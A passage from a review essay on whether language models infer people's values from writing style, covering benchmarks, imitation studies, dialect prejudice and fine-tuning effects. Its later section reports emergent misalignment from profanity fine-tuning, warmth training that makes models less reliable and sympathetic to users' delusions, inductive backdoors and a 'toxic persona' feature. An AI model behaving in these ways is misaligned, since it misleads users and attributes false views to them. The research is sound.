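The clearest case in which the model matched a participant's style but misjudged his values involved the wish to have power over people. The model rated him 5 on this value because he had enjoyed psychoanalysing the chatbot and provoking reactions from it, but he had rated himself 2. The model's explanation sounded like something he would have typed, but he said he asked such questions out of curiosity and for the challenge, without wanting to exploit anyone. How someone writes can also differ from how they want to write, as with the participant who resolved to drop his filler words.

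Another part of the study shows that an answer can seem right to people even if it isn't based on their writing. Participants rated answers to questions about wealth, community and their own lives by how much each answer was "like me", without knowing how the model had produced it. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers based on their chats scored 77%, those based only on their 19 questionnaire scores scored 73%, and those based on random values scored 51%. The chats helped most with personal details, such as a fear of heights. Yun and colleagues deliberately had the rating cover both a person's position and their way of speaking, so it doesn't measure how much each contributed.

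Finally, participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. One was based on their own answers to a 57-question questionnaire, and the other on the answers a model inferred from a month of conversation. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own answers. The other five had some good reasons for choosing the model's. One had misread several questions, and another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale. Questionnaires are therefore an imperfect standard, and some of the model's apparent errors may have been mistakes by the participants.

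### Testing form without content

None of these studies tested whether a model can infer someone's values from the form of their writing when the content is hidden. The two studies of value words looked mainly at content, since one discarded function words and the other counted only words that refer to values. Yun and colleagues gave the model whole conversations, in which participants talked about their families, jobs and worries.

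One way to run the experiment would be to give every participant the same facts and decisions, such as a meeting to confirm and a proposal to refuse, and ask them to write the emails as they normally would. The emails would then differ mostly in form, though some differences in content would remain, for instance if one writer asked after the recipient's children. To remove these, the researchers could replace nouns, verbs and adjectives with neutral placeholders, leaving the function words, punctuation, sentence lengths and layout.

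Researchers would also need the opposite version, in which a model rewrites everyone's ordinary emails and letters in one style but keeps the content. A model would then infer each person's values from the original texts, from the form alone and from the content alone. After removing the average ranking of values, as Ponizovskiy and colleagues did, the researchers could compare the results with a questionnaire and with a close friend's description.

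Predictions from writing style should also be compared with guesses based only on age, sex and occupation. Older people in the dictionary study, for example, referred more to tradition and conformity. If style reveals someone's age, a model could score above chance by assigning them the typical values of their age group. Style would have to predict values better than these demographic guesses before anyone could conclude that it reveals a person's own priorities.

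Such a study would need many more participants than Yun and colleagues had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 780 people. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 would take about 85 people, and a study of 20 would probably fail to detect one that size.

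## What language models learn when style and values come apart

A model that learns from someone's texts may learn how the person writes, what the person cares about, or both. Researchers have started to test models in cases where these lead to different outputs, but few of the tests use writing samples.

### A confound made and then broken

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately paired values with surface features in a user's past choices, then separated them in a test. For example, a user might repeatedly choose a formal option that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. A model then has to predict whether the user will choose an informal option that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The model has followed the value if it predicts the informal option, and the surface feature if it predicts the formal one.

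The benchmark's score is the share of test questions in which the model follows the value rather than the surface feature, so choosing at random would score about 0.5.

In one published trial, a user chooses between AI assistants for legal work. In all four examples, the user picks the tool that avoids harm. The test question then swaps how often the tools send updates.

| | Tool that avoids harm | Tool that corrects errors |
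|---|---|---|
| Four examples | Frequent updates (the user's choice) | Updates only when necessary |
| Test question | Updates only when necessary | Frequent updates |

The benchmark covers eleven values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty, justice and not harming others. The other five are Schwartz's security, conformity, tradition, universalism and benevolence. For the surface features, GPT-4o proposed pairs of opposites, and Ashkinaze and colleagues kept 20 that crowdworkers had rated as shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable. Following Frankfurt, the researchers define a shallow preference as something a person wants and a deep value as something the person wants to want. When 28 crowdworkers sorted pairs as shallow or deep, they agreed with the researchers 91% of the time on the features that made the final list.

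The benchmark tests what models infer from a user's recorded choices between short descriptions of AI tools. The user never writes anything. The surface features belong to the tools, and many of them, such as whether a tool adapts to its user, have nothing to do with writing style. A forum post about the benchmark, *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, makes the data sound like writing samples by describing kindness as "always expressed formally" and fairness as always expressed casually. The results apply to the four emails only by analogy, if we think of each email as a choice of one draft over another.

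Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 12,000 questions each. The models followed the value in 30% of trials. The researchers then repeated a sample of about 1,300 questions with two other prompts. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step in about 50 words before answering. In the other, they told it to go by the user's underlying values and put them ahead of shallow preferences if the two conflicted.

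| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
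| All models | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score, apparently because the models' written reasons often mentioned the surface features. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The number of examples barely changed the score, which was 0.31 with the fewest examples (the paper gives both four and five as the number) and 0.30 with either twenty or forty.

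Which value was tested mattered more. Models followed tradition in 51% of trials and universalism in 42%, but followed honesty and self-improvement least often. They tended to follow values that they rated as uncommon and distinctive. This may be because respect for traditional culture or religion stands out in a description of legal software, while nearly every tool could be called honest. If the same holds for writing, a model would detect an unusual value in someone's emails more easily than ordinary consideration for colleagues.

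### Whether the test has a right answer

The examples leave open what the user cares about, so a score of 0.30 does not mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Someone who wants to avoid harm and someone who wants frequent updates would make the same four choices about legal tools. As with the office emails, more examples of the same kind cannot show which value the user holds. Correct reasoning would therefore produce scores that stay flat from the fewest examples to forty, so the flat scores are not evidence that the models were slow to learn.

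The score doesn't measure confidence either. If a model gave the surface feature a 51% chance in every trial and always answered with its best guess, it would score 0. The result shows which way the models lean when the evidence is balanced, and leaning towards the surface feature is not obviously unreasonable. People choose software for how often it interrupts them, and both legal tools in the example have a respectable moral aim. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that values do not always guide choices and that predicting the option with the value is not always reasonable. They suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

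Ashkinaze and colleagues reply that ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. The prompt that told models to follow underlying values removed the ambiguity, but the score rose only to 0.33. In one check of whether models could recognise the values at all, the researchers told 20 people and the models which of two values a user preferred, then asked which tool the user would choose. People picked the tool with that value 91% of the time, and models 95%. Since the models could usually predict a choice from a named value, Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the hard part is inferring the value from choices alone.

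In a further check, people who were told the value and surface feature of each tool matched the tools to these labels 98% of the time, and models did so 99% of the time. These scores are limited evidence that either group recognized the values, because the surface feature alone would have been enough. Anyone who noticed which tool sent frequent updates could match the labels without thinking about harm.

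The reply is fairly strong, because a model that understood the instruction and the examples should have scored well above 0.5, but it has two weaknesses. First, the instruction does not tell the model which features count as values, and this is sometimes unclear from the texts. In the legal trial, one example says that regular updates may prevent problems, which makes frequent updates a way of avoiding harm. The error-correcting tool in the test question also deals with "potential" errors, so a user who cares about preventing harm could sensibly pick it. Second, models given the instruction had to answer immediately, while those that reasoned first did not receive the instruction. One would normally give a current model both the instruction and time to reason.

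No people took the main test, so it is unclear whether they would do better than language models. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which proposes a way to describe learned preferences in ordinary language, finds that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked to explain a choice in text, but also notes that alternatives can differ in thousands of ways. Someone shown four choices between legal tools might well say "she likes to be kept informed", which is a reasonable explanation but leads to the answer that the benchmark counts as shallow.

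The benchmark's examples always pair the value with the surface feature. A fairer test of learning would include a few that separate them. If the user once chose a harm-avoiding tool with few updates over an error-correcting tool with frequent ones, that choice would be evidence for the value, much as the long condolence letter was evidence for considerateness. A model that ignored such an example would be failing to use available evidence.

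Nobody seems to have published a rerun of *Deep Value Benchmark* on 2026 models. Its latest revision, from January 2026, covers the same nine models, all now far behind the best, so today's models may not lean the same way. The closest newer evidence is *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), which tested the GPT-5 series, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and others on preferences that users had expressed in conversation. Models did worse when they had to infer a related preference with a similar underlying reason than when the original preference applied. With a reminder in the prompt, several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored higher on the related preferences than they had on the original ones without it. Those models could evidently make the inference but often didn't unless reminded. However, the users had expressed their preferences, so the models didn't have to infer them from writing style.

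### Matching tone and matching opinion

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to predict how a given person would respond to something new, such as a news report or a Reddit post about a family quarrel. Their data contain 216,000 responses written by 26,000 real people. The responses include YouTube comments, book reviews, political discussions and business emails from the energy company Enron.

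The obvious method is to train a model to reproduce what people wrote, word by word. This training minimises

L = −Σ log π(w_t | x, w_1, …, w_{t−1})

where w_t is the t-th word of the real comment and x is the post together with a profile of the user. A word adds more to the total the less the model expected it. In practice models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.

This objective can favour style over opinion. For example, a fifty-word comment might have an average loss of 2 per word, or 100 in total, with only one word showing whether the writer supports a policy. Raising the model's probability for that word from 0.5 to 1 reduces the loss by log 2, or about 0.7. If the writer also uses five emojis, raising the probability of each from 0.05 to 0.5 reduces the loss by 5 × log 10, or about 11.5. These numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the contrast because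 an opinion usually affects more than one word. But the example shows how little a model may gain from representing an author's opinion, which weakens Andreas's argument.

HumanLM, the method Wu and colleagues propose, adds an intermediate step. During training, the model sometimes writes a comment and sometimes writes only a statement about the user, such as "disagrees with the policy". These statements cover the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and manner of communicating. Another language model scores how well each statement or comment agrees with what the user actually wrote, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Before writing a comment, the trained model reasons about the user's stance, goals and emotions.

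To compare methods, a language model acting as judge lists one to three key points in the real comment. It rates how well the generated comment matches each point, from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings into a coverage C. It then subtracts a penalty P for irrelevant or conflicting material:

score = max(0, C − P)

Suppose someone grieves for the victims of a fire and opposes the government's response. A generated comment that captures the grief perfectly but supports the government gets C = 0.5. A penalty of 0.3 for the conflict lowers its score to 0.2, or 20 on the results' 0-to-100 scale.

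Wu and colleagues started from a small model, Qwen3-8B, which averaged 9.5 across the six datasets before further training. Training it to reproduce comments lowered the average to 6.5. HumanLM averaged 13.2, and the best alternative, which was rewarded for whole comments but not for separate statements about the user, averaged 10.4. On the Enron emails, the dataset closest to the four office emails, HumanLM scored 6.7 and the best alternative 5.9. All of these scores are low, so even the best method missed most of what people went on to say.

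Wu and colleagues report that the imitation-trained model copied users' tone well but wrote overly long comments that "frequently hold opposite opinions" to the real ones. This matters to anyone who hopes to learn values by imitation, but the claim comes from reading the outputs, and the paper does not report how many opinions were reversed. The judge also penalises comments much longer than the original, so the excess length alone lowers the model's score.

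The judge also scored each comment for how well it reflected things like the user's stance and values. These scores show that the harm from imitation depended on the kind of text.

| Dataset | What the judge compared | Before training | Imitation | HumanLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, personal disputes | Stance | 38.8 | 22.7 | 49.9 |
| | Value | 36.2 | 23.1 | 46.9 |
| Enron emails | Stance | 27.5 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
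| | Value | 29.5 | 26.5 | 30.8 |
| Chats with AI assistants | Stance | 4.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| | Value | 8.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 |

On Reddit disputes, imitation training made the model much worse at matching people's stances and values. On emails, it made little difference to stance and slightly lowered the score for values. On chats, it improved both. The scores don't clearly support the praise for the model's tone. On Reddit, the score for manner of communicating, which covers tone and message structure, fell from 16.2 to 7.9.

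The imitation-trained model also differed from a personal email assistant in that it learned from thousands of people at once and used their profiles to tell them apart, whereas DITTO trains a separate model for each author. A model that averages over thousands of people may well miss an individual's opinions that a model trained only on that person would capture.

HumanLM is weak evidence that a model can infer someone's values from their writing style, because it was given profiles that already described people's values. For five of the six datasets, a separate language model had read up to 20 of each person's earlier responses and listed their interests, their way of communicating and 8 to 12 values, with quotations as evidence. HumanLM received this profile with every task. Its success shows that a model can learn to use a description of someone's values to predict what they will say.

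### A study with 111 people

Wu and colleagues also asked 111 crowdworkers to judge the models. Each participant answered questions about themselves, then read a Reddit post about a personal dispute and wrote a reply of at least 40 words. They then compared their reply with replies from three models that had received their profile. HumanLM's reply was the most similar for 41.4% of participants, against 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for the model rewarded only for whole comments. On average, participants rated the similarity of HumanLM's reply 6.5 out of 10. Some said its reply matched their stance and their main reasons, without adding points they did not find important.

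The paper gives two figures for the share of people who found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. The figure is 55.9% in the introduction, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative, and 68.6% in the section on the study. The lower figure is probably right, because 62 out of 111 people is 55.9%, while no whole number of people out of 111 gives 68.6%.

Participants had told the researchers about their values directly, ranking values such as freedom, health and wealth and explaining the order. They also described how they handle criticism from relatives, what determines whether they forgive someone, and how they express disagreement. A person's account of when they forgive people helps a model a good deal in predicting their view of a family quarrel.

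On some posts, a model may be able to match a participant's stance without knowing anything about that person. In one post from the study's instructions, two women hide their stepsister's passport so that she will have to stay home and look after their children, and most readers would probably side with the stepsister. Giving the model a different participant's profile would show how much the right profile contributes.

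The study left out the model trained to reproduce comments, so participants never judged whether its replies sounded like them but took the opposite side. The claim about reversed opinions is still based on the researchers' own reading.

### One person's messages over ten years

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, studied one person in much more depth. They used 72,652 private messages from a volunteer, spanning about ten years, to make a model imitate that person in several ways. Fine-tuning changed the model's parameters so that it wrote more like the messages. Retrieval didn't change the model but added past messages relevant to each question to the prompt. A related method organised the past messages into a memory, and two hybrids combined fine-tuning with retrieval or memory.

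The volunteer and the models answered 60 questions. Half were everyday conversational questions, such as what news the person had seen recently, and half asked for opinions or preferences, such as whether facts or opinions matter more in the news. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile.

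The strangers ranked some of the imitations above the real answers, but the friends ranked the volunteer's own answers first more often than any model's. An answer can seem right to someone who knows a few facts about a person and wrong to that person's friends, so judges who do not know the author, including GPT-4 in the tests of DITTO, may be unreliable.

Friends preferred fine-tuning to retrieval in 60.8% of comparisons. They preferred the combination to fine-tuning alone in 61.4%, and to retrieval alone in 69.4%. Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning helped mainly with everyday conversation, where tone, brevity and informal phrasing matter, and that retrieval and memory helped more with opinions. This is plausible, because retrieval and memory can supply what someone has said about a subject. But they support the split with a chart and a few examples, and report no separate significance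 test for it.

One example question is whether the volunteer prefers the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones. Friends ranked the answers, and a lower average rank means they thought the answer was more likely to be real.

| Method | Position taken | Reason given | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and fine-tuning | Against small cities | They are too slow to live in | 2.33 |
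| Retrieval and fine-tuning | Big cities | More possibilities | 3.17 |
| Fine-tuning only | None | Both have their appeal | 3.33 |
| Retrieval only | Leans to big cities | More opportunities, despite the competition | 3.50 |
| Memory only | Leans to big cities | More opportunities | 3.67 |

The volunteer had answered that big cities let you meet all kinds of people and see more. The fine-tuned model avoided the question, yet friends ranked its answer slightly above two that leaned toward the volunteer's view. The differences are small, and this is one question, but it shows how a familiar tone can make up for a missing opinion, even when the judges know the volunteer well.

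None of the models gave the volunteer's reason, though all four that took a position got the preference roughly right. Liking big cities for the variety of people might point to what Schwartz calls stimulation, while liking them for career opportunities might point to achievement. An assistant given only the preference would recommend the right cities, but might then suggest a job with long hours to someone who moved there to meet people.

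In another example, the models gave different preferences. Asked what films the volunteer liked, the fine-tuned model named mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval model named action and fantasy, and the combined model named science fiction. Someone can like all of these genres, but the retrieval model also named a specific favourite, *The Lord of the Rings*, which the combined model replaced with *Interstellar*. Adding fine-tuning therefore changed the stated preference as well as the style.

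Guo and colleagues also varied the length of the archive, giving the combination of memory and fine-tuning between one and ten years of recent messages. The word overlap between its answers and the volunteer's rose as the history grew to about eight years, then levelled off and fell slightly. The researchers suggest that older messages may contain outdated patterns. This would fit the account of habit, in which old texts can preserve behaviour after the reason for it has gone, but word overlap can't show whether the volunteer's values had changed.

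The study's main limitation is that it tested only one person. Retrieval would turn up more opinions for someone who states them often, and there would be more style to learn through fine-tuning if the person wrote unusually. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, was also small and is now old. A stronger model might infer opinions from the messages without looking them up, or copy the style from examples in its prompt.

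In *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with ten people, each of whom chatted with two partners for about three weeks. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a person's messages to one partner and tested it on that person's messages to the other. After fine-tuning, the model matched the person's manner better. It was right about whether the next message would reflect on the speaker's own feelings 77% of the time, up from 62%, and about whether it would check or follow up on what the partner had said 62% of the time, up from 40%. Similarity of content barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, shared wording stayed at 0.14, and similarity of meaning rose from 0.76 to 0.78, an increase that was not statistically significant.

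A low score for content can mean that the model failed to learn the person's views, or that the message had little to do with them. The next message in a chat often depends on something that happened that day, such as a missed bus, which the model could not have learned about from training on earlier messages.

### Poor extraction and missing evidence

When an imitation misses someone's values, either the texts did not reveal them or the model failed to pick them up. The studies by Guo, Zhu and Wu's groups help separate these explanations because they applied different methods to the same texts. Guo and colleagues found that looking up old messages helped with opinions that fine-tuning on the same archive had not reliably captured. Wu and colleagues found that rewarding a match in stance and values extracted more information from the Reddit comments than training on their exact words. In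 both cases, the texts contained information about the person that plain imitation left unused. A poor imitation is therefore weak evidence that a writing sample contains no information about its author's views.

The models' success with extra information also does not show that style reveals values, because that information came largely from content, such as a remembered remark about cities or a list of values drawn from earlier comments. None of these models had to infer values from sentence length, greetings or punctuation alone. In the Deep Value Benchmark, the examples do not contain enough information to determine what the user cares about, so even a better model could not have worked it out from them. The benchmark shows that older models tended to assume the surface feature was what mattered to the user.

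Better extraction would also help little with the four office emails. Suppose a developer trained a model, as in HumanLM, to generate a statement of the author's values before writing. The statement might be "efficiency matters more than pleasantries". A judge comparing it with the emails would give it a high score, because the emails are short and have no greetings. The score would be just as high if the author had typed the emails on a phone and hated how they read, since the judge checks only whether the statement agrees with the text.

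## How models attach assumed beliefs and traits to a style

A model writing the condolence letter has to choose how warm to make it, but the four office emails don't show how much their author cares about warmth. Unless it gets more information from the user, it has to fill the gap from its training data, where certain writing styles are associated with certain kinds of people. If short messages without greetings mostly come from brisk managers in that data, the model may write to the neighbour as a brisk manager would.

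### A correct average and a wrong guess

Bayes' rule describes how such a guess should work. It multiplies the initial odds that a writer belongs to one group rather than another by how many times more common the style is in the first group. When the writers who cared about brevity and those who cared about considerateness sent equally short emails, that number was one, so the odds didn't change. Often, though, a style is more common in one group.

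Take an invented population of 1,000 office workers, half of whom put efficiency before warmth:

| | Leave out greetings | Use greetings |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency first | 300 | 200 |
| Warmth first | 150 | 350 |

Efficiency-first people are twice as likely as the other group to leave out greetings, so a missing greeting raises the odds that the writer is efficiency-first from 1:1 to 2:1. A model that treats everyone who omits greetings as efficiency-first is right about 300 people and wrong about 150. Those 150 get a cooler letter than they would have written, even though the model's statistics about the population are exactly correct.

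More emails can make the mistake worse. Suppose each of these workers either always or never uses a greeting. Four emails without one are no more informative than a single email, so the probability of "efficiency first" stays at 67%. A model that counted them as four independent pieces of evidence would double the odds four times, to 16 to 1, and put the probability at 94%.

The group averages can also be wrong. Language models learn from what people write about a group as well as from what its members write, so they can pick up prejudices about the group.

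### Guessing who wrote a text

An early test, *Language Models Model Us*, gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles. The model identified the writer's gender 86% of the time, ethnicity 82% and college education 79%. Guessing from the population alone would have scored between 50% and 60%. Excluding profiles with words that revealed the writer's gender made little difference. The model also identified gender about 80% of the time from student essays on set topics, so it did not depend entirely on people describing themselves.

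GPT-3.5 did badly at guessing sexual orientation. It was right 67% of the time, whereas calling everyone straight would have been right 93% of the time. It seems to have given too much weight to cues in the text and too little to how common each orientation was, as people do when a stereotype misleads them.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends this to politics. The researchers had GPT-4o and a small Llama model guess from people's online posts whether they were Republicans or Democrats. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing gets about 0.5 here. GPT-4o scored 0.61 when it guessed from a user's non-political comments in a single Reddit community, and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user. Posts about religion were more revealing than posts about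 music, fashion or sport.

The Reddit figure probably overstates how well the model does. The researchers chose users whose comments had earned approval in a strongly partisan community, and these users may fit their party's stereotype better than most voters do. The clues also came largely from content, such as mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift, rather than style.

### Dialect and judgements of character

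*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) isolates the effect of style. It adapts an experiment in which listeners hear two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. Language models read tweets in African American English and the same tweets in Standard American English, then predicted what the speakers were like.

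*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) summarises the finding that most of the models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than those in any human stereotype of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The associations were more favourable when the prompt named the speaker's race. Neither increasing model size nor training on human feedback removed the hidden prejudice.

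Abdullah and Orji repeated the test on ten open-weight models with 260 sentences, adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. For each adjective that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate, they computed

q = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | Standard American English)

with an adjustment for the adjective's length. For negative adjectives, q averaged 0.154 for African American English, which makes them about 17% more probable, and 0.123 for Pidgin. For Nigerian Standard English it was −0.167, so the models linked those speakers with negative adjectives less than they did speakers of the American standard.

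These effects are small. Dialect moved the probabilities only modestly more than replacing "the person who likes red" with "the person who likes blue" did. Some of the shifts don't form a consistent judgement, since Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable in the roommate test. But the direction was much the same across the models, and some associations were specific, such as Pidgin more than doubling the probability of "foreign" for a neighbour.

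The Nigerian results matter most for imitation because one person may write Standard English to a landlord and Pidgin to a friend. A model that inferred character from dialect would attribute different traits to that person depending on which messages it was given.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, matched across dialects, for traits such as intelligence and politeness. When the models rated one tweet at a time, most differences between the dialects were small to moderate. They were largest for how articulate a tweet seemed, which is arguably a judgement of the writing, and close to zero for determination. The gaps widened when the models rated both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects in these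 side-by-side comparisons often widened the gaps further, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues had found. So it isn't safe to assume that prejudice in newer models stays hidden or has disappeared.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, chat history and explicit labels as signals of the same demographic group. It finds that the choice of signal changes the conclusion, so a result from one cue can't be assumed to hold for the others.

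Style also affects what a model writes for its user. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and made two versions of each, one with more and one with fewer of the features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". Four older models generally wrote plainer drafts in response to the version with more of these features, and GPT-4's drafts were also less formal. Adding a man's or woman's name had no such effect.

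The formality of the request explained only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of GPT-4's email drafts, so the models were not simply copying the request's tone. That doesn't prove they had guessed the user's gender, and someone who writes "maybe we could" may well want a relaxed email. But a user who hedges out of habit and needs a formal letter would get a draft that is too relaxed, without knowing why.

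A model's assumptions about a user's beliefs can even change its factual answers. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models gave more conservative answers to factual questions for older users and more liberal ones for younger users.

### Training on a manner of writing

In all of these tests, the model infers another person's traits. Fine-tuning on a style can also change the character the model itself adopts, which is easy to mistake for knowledge of a person. If a model trained to swear becomes rude, its rudeness is not evidence that any person is rude.

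*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an experiment in which a pseudonymous researcher fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 factual answers that another model had rewritten with swearing. Two models screened out answers that had become hostile or inaccurate. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks.

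The fine-tuned model became cruder and more opinionated, and sometimes less coherent. An automatic grader rated many of its answers as badly misaligned, but the researcher read the 75 worst and found only 10 clearly malicious and another 2 merely selfish. The grader marked answers down for swearing even when told to ignore it. The researcher concluded that all 75 fitted the sort of person who swears a lot. The model had apparently learned a character along with the vocabulary, though the evidence comes from one small model and mostly one reader's judgement.

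In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran a larger and better controlled test. They rewrote the replies in 1,617 conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the warmer replies. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 when the user stated a false belief. Two models trained on colder versions of the same replies did about as well as before or better, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase. People often soften the truth to be kind, and the models may have learned to associate warmth with doing so.

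Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, come closest to showing that tone can change a model's outlook. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about food safety that were accurate but sounded like a wellness magazine and often mentioned purity. They measured how firmly the model contradicted users who described dangerous delusions.

| Training answers | Pushback score |
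|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.74 |
| Accurate, in a wellness tone | 0.58 |
| Selective marketing for food supplements | 0.59 |
| Pseudoscience | 0.10 |

When a user said that a 5G mast was causing intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the user, while the model with the wellness tone sympathised. A broader score for how credulous the answers were is harder to interpret. It rose by 0.48 on health questions, but also by 0.27 on control questions about topics such as jigsaw puzzles, so the judging model was probably scoring tone as well as belief.

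Training a model on someone's tastes can also shift the political views it expresses. Graham and colleagues trained a model on 100 conversational answers that favoured country music and mentioned no politics. On questions designed to draw out hard-right views, it scored 0.65 for extremity, compared with 0.09 for the original model. Models trained on left- or right-leaning economics also changed how often they chose to turn left or right in the literal sense. Some of the shift may therefore come from loose associations between words rather than a worked-out ideology.

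Training a model on a taste doesn't always produce the expected stereotype. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become conservative and the second liberal. Instead, both copies' political answers shifted in much the same way, towards more support for gun rights and for abortion. Their answers also became less consistent, so part of the shift may be incoherence.

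*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in which a model trained to give bird names from the 19th century began to act as if it lived then.

One explanation is that models learn to represent different kinds of author, as Andreas argued, and fine-tuning selects among them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns inside GPT-4o that correspond to such characters. A "toxic persona" pattern had the most control over whether the model misbehaved. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a blunt person's emails, the fine-tuning might therefore select a blunt character with opinions the person has never held. Because the model writes under that person's name, readers would attribute those opinions to the person.

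The risk depends on the method and the data. Graham and colleagues found that five examples in a prompt usually moved the model in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but much less on topics outside the examples. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues could not reliably cause broad misconduct by fine-tuning on human-written documents, although artificial questions and answers based on the same content did (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). An ordinary archive of emails may therefore be safer than these experiments suggest, particularly if the assistant only consults it and is not fine-tuned on it.

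### Why taste and ideology go together

The link models make between country music and conservatism reflects a real pattern among Americans. In *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) drew on more than 40 years of American survey data and found 14,436 statistically significant correlations involving lifestyle. Liberals were more likely to enjoy jazz and reggae, for example, and conservatives gospel and country. A model that ignored these patterns would make worse guesses over many users.

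Age, class, education and similar traits left much of the correlation between tastes and politics unexplained, so DellaPosta and colleagues simulated people who mix with those like themselves and copy one another. Tiny initial differences grew into wide cultural divisions, and even opinions with no natural connection became correlated. If tastes and politics became linked this way, someone may like country music because their friends do, not because it expresses their values.

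A taste for lattes may reflect a person's political outlook. Political Science Now's *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* describes a 2018 study which confirmed that liberals prefer them. Income, gender and the local supply of lattes did not explain the link, but attitudes to globalisation did, since conservatives tended to avoid foreign-sounding products. A model can't use the correlation alone to distinguish a taste that reflects an outlook from one that merely accompanies it.

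A guess from style is therefore a reasonable starting point when mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, such as in choosing the length of a first draft. It is a poor basis for attributing convictions to someone, and anything the person says directly should quickly outweigh it. If the writer in the invented example says they want people to feel welcome, and warmth-first people are 20 times as likely as efficiency-first people to say this, the odds shift from 2 to 1 for efficiency to 10 to 1 for warmth.

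The user may never make such a remark if the assistant's guess stays hidden. If the assistant drafts a letter that is cool in tone and the tired user sends it unchanged, the letter joins the samples of the user's writing. The next time the assistant draws on those samples, it would treat its own assumption as evidence about the person.

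## Whether preferences learned from writing carry over to new tasks

Someone who has given an assistant four office emails may ask it for a fifth, then for the condolence letter, then for help choosing flowers, and later for advice on a job abroad. Each request is further from the samples than the one before:

- Another office email is a new prompt in the same genre.
- The condolence letter belongs to a new genre.
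- Choosing flowers is a new kind of task, because the assistant has to pick something instead of writing it.
- The job abroad belongs to a new area of life, and the emails may contain nothing that bears on the decision.

Most tests of style imitation use only new prompts in the same genre. Tests that go beyond that genre usually give the model richer material, such as surveys, purchase histories or diaries.

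### One person in several registers

People write differently to different readers, which linguists call audience design. Someone who sends a manager "Figures attached" may send a sister three paragraphs and a joke. A writing sample therefore reflects both the person and the situation, and the four office emails cover only one situation.

This is also a problem for programs that identify authors. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) surveys that field and describes a comparison by the linguist Grieve of two opinion columnists with similar backgrounds at the same newspaper. Function words distinguished the two columnists, as they had distinguished Hamilton from Madison. Grieve argues that this was because the columnists had chosen slightly different registers for the same job. Wang leaves open whether he is right. But another study in the survey searched three million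 words for Tony Blair's personal turns of phrase and found that most of the candidates came from the register.

### Another text of the same kind

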